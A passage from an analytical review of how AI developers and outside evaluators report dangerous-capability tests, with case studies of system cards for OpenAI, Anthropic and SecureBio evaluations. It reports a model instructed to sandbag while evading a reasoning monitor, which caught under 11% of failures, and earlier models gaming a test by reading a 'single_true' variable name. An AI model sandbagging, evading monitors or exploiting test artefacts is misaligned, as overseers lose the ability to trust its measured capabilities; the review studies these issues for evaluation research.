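Coding mistakes are unlikely to explain the 1.18%. Suppose six settings applied to each paper and the coding model recognized each disclosed setting 95% of the time, with independent errors. It would then give full credit to about 74% (0.95<sup>6</sup>) of the papers that deserved it. The true share would be about 1.6%, which would not change the conclusion.

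The missing test dates made the survey's main question harder to answer. Gringras and Salahshoor wanted to know how far the tested models were behind the best available at the time, as measured by an Epoch AI index on which GPT-5 scores 150. Where a paper gave no test date, they assumed the test took place 180 days before publication, which put the median paper 10.45 points behind. Assuming no delay raised the gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a year reduced it to 3.83. Among the 746 papers that had a usable date and a model with a score on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. Those papers may differ from the rest in other ways, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 10.45-point gap reflects researchers choosing weaker models and how much reflects slow publication.

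### Which omissions recur, and why the figures differ

All of the surveys that looked for test settings found that most were missing, although they set very different standards:

| Survey | What counted as documenting the set-up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Any mention of an elicitation method | 3 of 8 companies |
| Reed and colleagues | The prompts, sampling methods, tools and scaffolds for a test | No test in 3 reports |
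| Reuel and colleagues | Temperature and token limit, plus three details for agents | 3.5% of 50,461 combinations |
| Gringras and Salahshoor | Every setting that applied to the model | 1.18% of 3,052 papers |

Gemini 2.5 Pro appears in the first two rows with opposite results. The Future of Life Institute credited Google DeepMind with describing scaffolds, tools, repeated attempts and prompting, mostly for cyber tests. Reed and colleagues looked only at chemical and biological tests and found no adequate description of elicitation for any of them. Both findings can be correct, because a company can name several techniques somewhere in a report without giving the full set-up for any biology test.

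Some disagreements between surveys come from the choice of documents. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor found that 18.4% of papers gave the date of the test, but they cite an earlier audit by Ko and colleagues of 159 medical papers in which 50.9% did. Part of the difference is due to the field, because the share in *Frontier Lag* is 28% for papers on medicine and only 5% for papers on coding. Ko and colleagues also took their papers from the top tenth of journals, which may have stricter editors. Even in those journals, only 49.1% of the papers gave the exact prompt and 6.3% stated whether the model could search the web, although 96.9% named the version of the model.

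The surveys also disagree on whether reporting is improving. The Foundation Model Transparency Index found a sharp fall in transparency, but Reed and colleagues had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed, and full documentation in academic papers has become slightly more common. The index covers topics such as training data and the use of models, so companies could have become more secretive about those while writing more about their safety tests. No survey has applied the same evaluation checklist to the same companies over several years, which would be needed to settle the question.

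Survey results also depend on how researchers code the documents. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) counts safety-related words in the cards of models that anyone can download. The counts depended mainly on which company had built the model, and a model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how thorough its documentation was. But a warning that a model "may generate harmful content" adds to the count, and the paper finds that many safety sections offer such warnings without describing any test, so they would have scored almost nothing under STREAM.

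After test settings, the most common gap is in independence. Staufer and colleagues found almost nothing about how evaluators had been chosen and paid, and the transparency index found little third-party involvement. *Evaluation Cards* found that 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks had results from only one party. Another gap is in the limits of the conclusions. No report in the STREAM comparison gave concrete conditions that would have overturned its findings, and none of the 20 in the audit cards survey stated when its findings would expire.

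Standards may partly explain the low scores. Staufer and colleagues also examined 21 laws, voluntary norms and company policies. Only eight covered disclosures about the integrity of the evaluation process, and only two covered the evaluators' access and resources. The 20 reports scored lowest on these same two subjects. This doesn't prove that better rules would produce better reports, but evaluators are unlikely to regularly volunteer details that few standards cover.

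### What a missing detail means

When a report omits the test date, the prompt or the level of access to the model, the omission can only be a failure of reporting, because every test has all three. When a report doesn't mention a check, the check may never have been done. Four of the 20 reports in the audit cards survey stated whether anyone had reviewed the work before publication. Some of the other 16 may have been reviewed carefully and others not at all, and a survey of published text can't distinguish between them.

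Reed and colleagues describe a practice that OpenAI left out of its o3 report. The company sets internal "indicative thresholds" in advance for deciding when a model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. OpenAI didn't state in the report which results would have led to a different conclusion, so the report got no credit under that criterion. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but didn't explain how the results would combine to raise or lower its overall risk assessment.

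Evaluators may omit information for reasons other than secrecy. One person interviewed by Staufer and colleagues said that evaluators often leave out how they were selected and trained because they are short of time or think the technical details are enough to show the quality of their work. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) reports an audit of documents for 14 image and video generators. Only the cards for OpenAI's Sora models had sections on child safety, but the paper cautions against concluding that the other companies had no safeguards.

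An undisclosed check supports a safety case no more than a missing one does. If the developer did the check, it can publish the result or show it to a trusted reviewer; otherwise, it has to go back and do the check.

As with STREAM, a high score in these surveys does not guarantee a good test. Staufer and colleagues would give full marks to a report whose authors said that nobody had reviewed it and explained why. Reuel and colleagues warn that their completeness score does not measure rigour.

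Even an accurate description may not reveal a test's faults. In its o3 report, OpenAI stated that it had used a version of the virology test in which the model picks a single answer. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, which suggested that o3 was no better at the task. SecureBio, the organization behind the test, later ran both models on a harder version that required them to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Reed and colleagues think the easier version may have been unable to detect the improvement. Readers of OpenAI's report would have needed the results of the second test to see why the format mattered.

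## Case studies of individual evaluation reports

Close readings of individual reports complement surveys of missing details by showing how a single detail can change a report's conclusion. Each case study covers what the evaluators claimed, why the test was relevant, how they elicited the model's abilities, how they checked the data, and which limits they admitted. A few chosen cases can prove that a fault is possible and show what readers would have needed to spot it, but they can't show how common it is. These cases mostly concern biology and come from organizations that publish more than many others, so they are a poor guide to the rest of the industry.

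### Two models with the same score

In OpenAI's o3 report of April 2025, o3 and o1 both scored 59% on the single-answer version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory troubleshooting. SecureBio later ran a harder version, in which a model must select all the true statements and no false ones, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. SecureBio published its recommendation to use the harder version only after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI had not ignored it.

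The harder format magnifies small differences in knowledge. If a question has five statements and a model judges each one correctly with probability *q*, independently of the others, it gets credit with probability *q*<sup>5</sup>, which is about 35% if *q* is 0.81 and 44% if *q* is 0.85. A gain of four points per statement could therefore produce the nine-point gap. In the single-answer format, a model can get credit by recognizing one true statement even if it is wrong about the others, so the same gain might raise its score by only a few points.

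OpenAI could easily have missed a gain of that size. It published no confidence intervals for this test. If both scores came from about 322 questions, the size of the current set, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be almost ±8 points. The tie was therefore weak evidence that the models were equally capable, though a question-by-question comparison might have narrowed the interval.

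Reed and colleagues think the easier version may have reached its ceiling. If so, about four in ten questions must have been impossible to get right for reasons other than a lack of knowledge, such as faulty answer keys. SecureBio's comparison is also uncertain. With 322 questions and independent scores, the interval for its nine-point difference runs from about 1.5 to 16.5 points. OpenAI had also used an early edition with slightly different questions, so both the questions and the format differed.

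Google DeepMind's June 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores on six chemical and biological tests only with those of earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved somewhat on each. The results looked much more worrying when Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts, because Gemini was ahead of the experts on three tests and plausibly level with them on the other three.

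The experts took a harder version of the virology test than Gemini, which picked single answers, so the comparison favours Gemini, as Reed and colleagues disclose. A developer that borrows a baseline from a benchmark's original paper has to check that the people and the model took the same version of the test.

In its May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons and the steps in making them. Readers couldn't tell whether the questions required the model to recall facts or plan a project, or whether a general answer was enough. One example question with the dangerous details removed would have helped. The test was also small, so a model that answered 20 of the 33 questions correctly (61%) would have a 95% Wilson interval of 44% to 75%.

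This omission would have done more harm if Anthropic had used the vague test to justify weaker safeguards. According to a published summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for the model, the company couldn't rule out that the model gave enough help to require its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, and released the model with them.

### GPT-6 Astra and help for novices

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) fills two of the gaps in the o3 report. OpenAI now uses the harder format of the virology test and publishes the "indicative thresholds" that it previously kept internal. It treats Astra as High in biology and chemistry, meaning that the model could give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. OpenAI hypothesizes that novices mainly lack practical laboratory skills, so it ran four tests of troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, which people usually learn by doing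 the work.

| Test | Questions | Indicative threshold | Score with refusals counted as wrong | Score with refusals counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published protocols (ProtocolQA) | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

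For three of the tests, the threshold is the 80th percentile of the experts' scores. For the tacit knowledge test, it is the score that the experts' most common answers would earn. OpenAI gives the number of experts behind the other three baselines: 36 for virology, 19 for published protocols and 12 for unpublished ones. With only 12 experts, the 80th percentile depends on the scores of two or three of them.

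The tacit knowledge result depends on how OpenAI treats refusals. The percentages correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers. If refusals count as wrong, Astra scores well below the 80% threshold. If they count as right, it scores well above. If OpenAI excluded them, Astra would score 38 out of 44, or 86%, with a Wilson interval from 73% to 94%. That interval includes the threshold, so the result doesn't show whether Astra matches the experts.

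OpenAI bases its conclusion on the highest of these figures, which it calls a conservative upper bound. This choice is sensible for deciding on safeguards, but it can make a more cautious model look more capable. OpenAI warns that safety training caused most of the sharp rise in some of Astra's scores. It uses automated detectors to identify refusals but gives no error rates for these detectors in the biology section, even though a missed refusal would lower the supposed upper bound.

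The documentation of elicitation is still thin. OpenAI states that it tried various methods, "including scaffolding and prompting where relevant", and that the results are a lower bound on what the model could do. Reed and colleagues quote almost the same caveat from the o3 report. This caveat applies to every test, so it doesn't help readers judge how far a particular score falls below the model's real ability. The text of the biology section doesn't give the prompts, token limits or number of attempts for the four tests of the model's help to novices. OpenAI did plot results at different levels of reasoning effort in its GPT-5.6 card, and such curves at least show whether more effort still improves scores.

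OpenAI describes the question writers and reviewers in some detail. For the unpublished protocols, scientists with doctorates wrote down procedures they had used, altered any that came from publications, and introduced realistic mistakes, which independent experts then reviewed. But OpenAI doesn't state who or what graded the short answers in this test or in ProtocolQA. The text also gives no margins of error for the four scores, although the card includes 95% intervals for tests of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

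These gaps do little to weaken the High finding because OpenAI presents it as a precaution. Three of the four scores exceed their thresholds, and the virology score is well above its threshold even if refusals count as wrong answers. OpenAI is considering retiring two of the other tests because models may have reached the tests' ceilings. That would leave one score above its threshold and one below, so another High finding would need better evidence.

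### GPT-6 Astra and novel threats

The same card contains a negative finding, which needs stronger support. OpenAI concludes that Astra doesn't reach Critical, the level at which a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or complete the whole engineering process without people. Four tests of biological prediction support this conclusion. OpenAI also ran three of them on a "helpful-only" version, which it had trained not to refuse, and reports those scores separately.

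| What the model had to predict | Threshold | Astra | Helpful-only version |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well altered virus shells package DNA (rank correlation) | 0.600 | 0.528 | Not given separately |
| How mutations affect a human protein (R²) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| How well coronaviruses enter cells through different mammals' receptors (composite score) | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations appear as a bacterial virus and its host's DNA evolve (prediction error, lower is better) | 9.40 | 13.13 | 12.58 |

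The data are a strength of this part of the card. OpenAI scored the predictions against laboratory measurements, so no one had to judge whether an answer sounded right. The three new tests use unpublished results, which makes contamination less likely. For the human protein, which researchers have studied extensively, OpenAI also excluded well-known mutations from the scored set.

The relevance of these tests is less certain. OpenAI acknowledges that the coronavirus experiment introduced no new mutations and that the bacterial viruses don't infect people. It argues that if a model does poorly on a narrow prediction task, it may also struggle with the harder problem of designing something new. That is reasonable if the design work requires the model to make such predictions itself. But an expert could use a specialized program for the predictions and the model for help in choosing experiments.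 OpenAI also lists creative ideation as a separate obstacle that these tests don't directly measure.

The thresholds are provisional. OpenAI set those for the three new tests using internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and says that doing so was difficult. It began working on replacements for older tests before it evaluated Astra, but doesn't state whether it fixed the new thresholds before seeing the scores. It also gives no rule for combining the results, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI would have declared Astra Critical if the model had scored 0.61 on the virus shells and low on the other tests.

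Better equipment might also change that result. Astra could use Python and web search for the task, but its computer had no graphics processor. Someone with one could train a larger prediction model on the 5,000 examples that OpenAI supplied. Astra scored 0.528 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.529. The newer model may have been no better at the task, or the set-up may have limited both.

The card's section on monitoring gives a more general reason for caution. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate failures, though it had caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't catch covert sandbagging reliably. Astra was following instructions, so this isn't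 evidence that it held back on the biology tests. But the Critical finding depends on low scores, and OpenAI doesn't discuss this problem in the biology section.

OpenAI also explains why it is retiring two older tests, and this may be the most useful disclosure in the section. In one test, the model saw five candidate proteins and had to identify those that would bind to a target. Only one ever did, but the model wasn't supposed to know that. OpenAI read the transcripts and found that some earlier versions of the model had worked this out from a variable whose name included "single_true".

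A model that knew the secret and guessed at random would score about 20%, uncomfortably close to the old threshold of 30%. Both the released Astra and the helpful-only version scored 0.0%. These scores are hard to interpret on their own, because Astra may have lacked the biological knowledge, or it may have kept naming several proteins, or none, and received no credit.

In the other retired test, models designed DNA sequences, and prediction programs estimated how well proteins would bind to them. OpenAI had required a model to beat an existing design program in 90% of comparisons, and Astra did so in 11.27%. OpenAI now worries that a higher score could show only that a model had learned to imitate the prediction programs' errors. It had used both tests as interim evidence about earlier models, so the tests' faults also weaken the conclusions in earlier reports.

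### Claude Opus 5.5 and reasoning by comparison

In the executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities, which concern known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2 capabilities, which concern novel ones. It argues mainly from similarity to an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across Anthropic's tests. It also hadn't improved on several weaknesses that limit its ability to replace scarce human experts and that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in Mythos 5.1.

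The evidence about weaknesses is more informative than the overall similarity, because two models can have nearly equal average scores even if one has overcome the most important obstacle. But Anthropic refers only to "several" of the weaknesses, so there may have been improvement on others. The conclusion follows if any one weakness is enough to prevent a model from reaching CB-2. But if Anthropic ruled out Mythos 5.1 because of all its weaknesses together, it would need to explain why the remaining ones are enough.

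A comparison also carries over any mistake in the earlier assessment. If the evaluators used the same weak prompts on both models, they could correctly find that the models performed alike and still miss a dangerous capability in both. Small increases can also add up over several releases, which is a reason to test each model directly for the disqualifying weaknesses.

Equally capable models can pose different risks if one is cheaper or faster to run. In *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on the previous Opus model's card, Zvi Mowshowitz accepted a similar inference from equal ability to equal risk, provided that a lower price and higher speed didn't change the answer. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Opus 5.5 costs 40% less to run than Opus 5 on typical workloads. An attacker who could afford ten attempts at a task with Opus 5 could therefore afford about 16 with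 Opus 5.5. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would rise from 65% to 81%.

Readers who compare findings over time also need to check the definition of CB-2. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' documents, reports that the definition used to focus on helping moderately resourced teams with expert support. It reports that the new definition requires a model to be able to functionally substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification. ConductAtlas rates its confidence in the record as only medium, but Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also lists an updated threshold for novel weapons. A model that greatly helped a capable team without being able to replace its best specialists might meet the old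 definition but not the new one.

Anthropic names METR and a firm called Frontier Design among the model's outside evaluators. METR's work can't support the biology finding because it covered only the model's effect on AI research. METR had access for ten business days, used five tasks and received no payment (METR, 2026). It drafted its summary, Anthropic could review and edit the draft, and METR approved the final text.

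Even on AI research, METR did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic's statement that external testing was "consistent with" its conclusion on AI research is therefore weaker than it may sound, because the same results might also have been consistent with a different conclusion.

### SecureBio's tests of OpenAI's models

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 on biology. Its evaluators had access to the models from 2 to 9 April 2026. OpenAI had switched off its biological content filters, but the models could still refuse requests. SecureBio ran its knowledge tests at least ten times at the highest reasoning setting named in its report. Three experts with doctorates also spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversations with the models.

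The newer version scored 52.0% on the virology test, higher than every human expert who had taken it. SecureBio gives a margin of 0.3 points, which is so small that it can cover only the variation between runs of the same 322 questions. A 95% interval for similar questions in general would extend about 5 points in each direction. SecureBio also discloses that its experts often answered only some of the questions, so their percentile ranks are less exact than they appear.

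Refusals caused more trouble on practical tasks. On a set of protein design tasks, the model refused so often that SecureBio could draw few conclusions. Sometimes it said it was refusing, then solved part or all of the task anyway. In the planning task, every run contained a refusal, yet some runs still earned points. SecureBio's corrected score excludes any run with a refusal, even if the model went on to give useful answers, so the planning task had no runs left to score. The corrected score can also be inflated if a model refuses difficult questions and answers easy ones.

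By June, OpenAI was providing a version without learned refusals. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* shows how much that access matters. In one task, the model has to design genetic sequences that would get past the screening used by companies that make DNA to order. The version intended for release refused outright, but the one without refusals got the highest score SecureBio had recorded, using a known method that would be inconvenient in practice.

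SecureBio's findings broadly agree with OpenAI's where both measured the same thing. In the Astra card, OpenAI reports that SecureBio measured 57.8% on the virology test after excluding refusals. OpenAI's own results come to about 60% calculated the same way. The versions and set-ups may have differed, but both scores are far above the experts' 31%, so an outside team has confirmed one of the main results behind the High finding.

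The agreement is less clear for Critical. SecureBio found that Astra and its helpful-only version were the first models it had tested that could generate designable proteins within the limits of its task. On OpenAI's own test of virus shells, Astra did not improve on GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests measure different skills, so both results can be correct. OpenAI summarizes SecureBio's findings, but it bases its conclusion about Critical on its own four tests and doesn't explain how much weight it gave the outside results.

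SecureBio also doesn't organize its conclusions around OpenAI's thresholds. It thought that GPT-5.5's refusals probably limited the model's usefulness to novices, but that experienced people might still get help with planning and with finding the main obstacles in their research. Beside this conclusion, SecureBio stated that it had not systematically tested whether a determined user could get around the refusals. OpenAI's High threshold concerns novices, while its Critical threshold concerns help with novel threats or fully automated work. An expert who uses a model to plan a known kind of attack falls partly between the two.

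Figures from different reports may not be comparable even when the same organization ran the tests. In its GPT-5.6 Sol report, SecureBio states that the model recovered 82% of the published performance of the biological AI tools it tried to reproduce. In the Astra card, OpenAI gives 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 83% for the helpful-only version of Astra "across the same six tasks". Comparing 82% with 83% would suggest a gain of one percentage point, but the gain on the same tasks is 14 points. A different set of tasks probably explains much of the gap between the two GPT-5.6 Sol figures, but the version of the model or its set-up may also have changed.

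SecureBio reports that OpenAI suggested ways to elicit the model's best performance but left SecureBio in control of the methods. SecureBio also says that it follows published principles based on AEF-1, the standard for independent evaluators. However, neither the main text of its GPT-5.5 report nor its summary on GPT-5.6 Sol states who paid for the work or whether OpenAI had to approve the wording, as it did for METR's post. SecureBio did report that GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best models refused over 90%. Publishing this unflattering result is some evidence of independence, but readers could judge SecureBio's independence more easily if it disclosed payment and editing rights.
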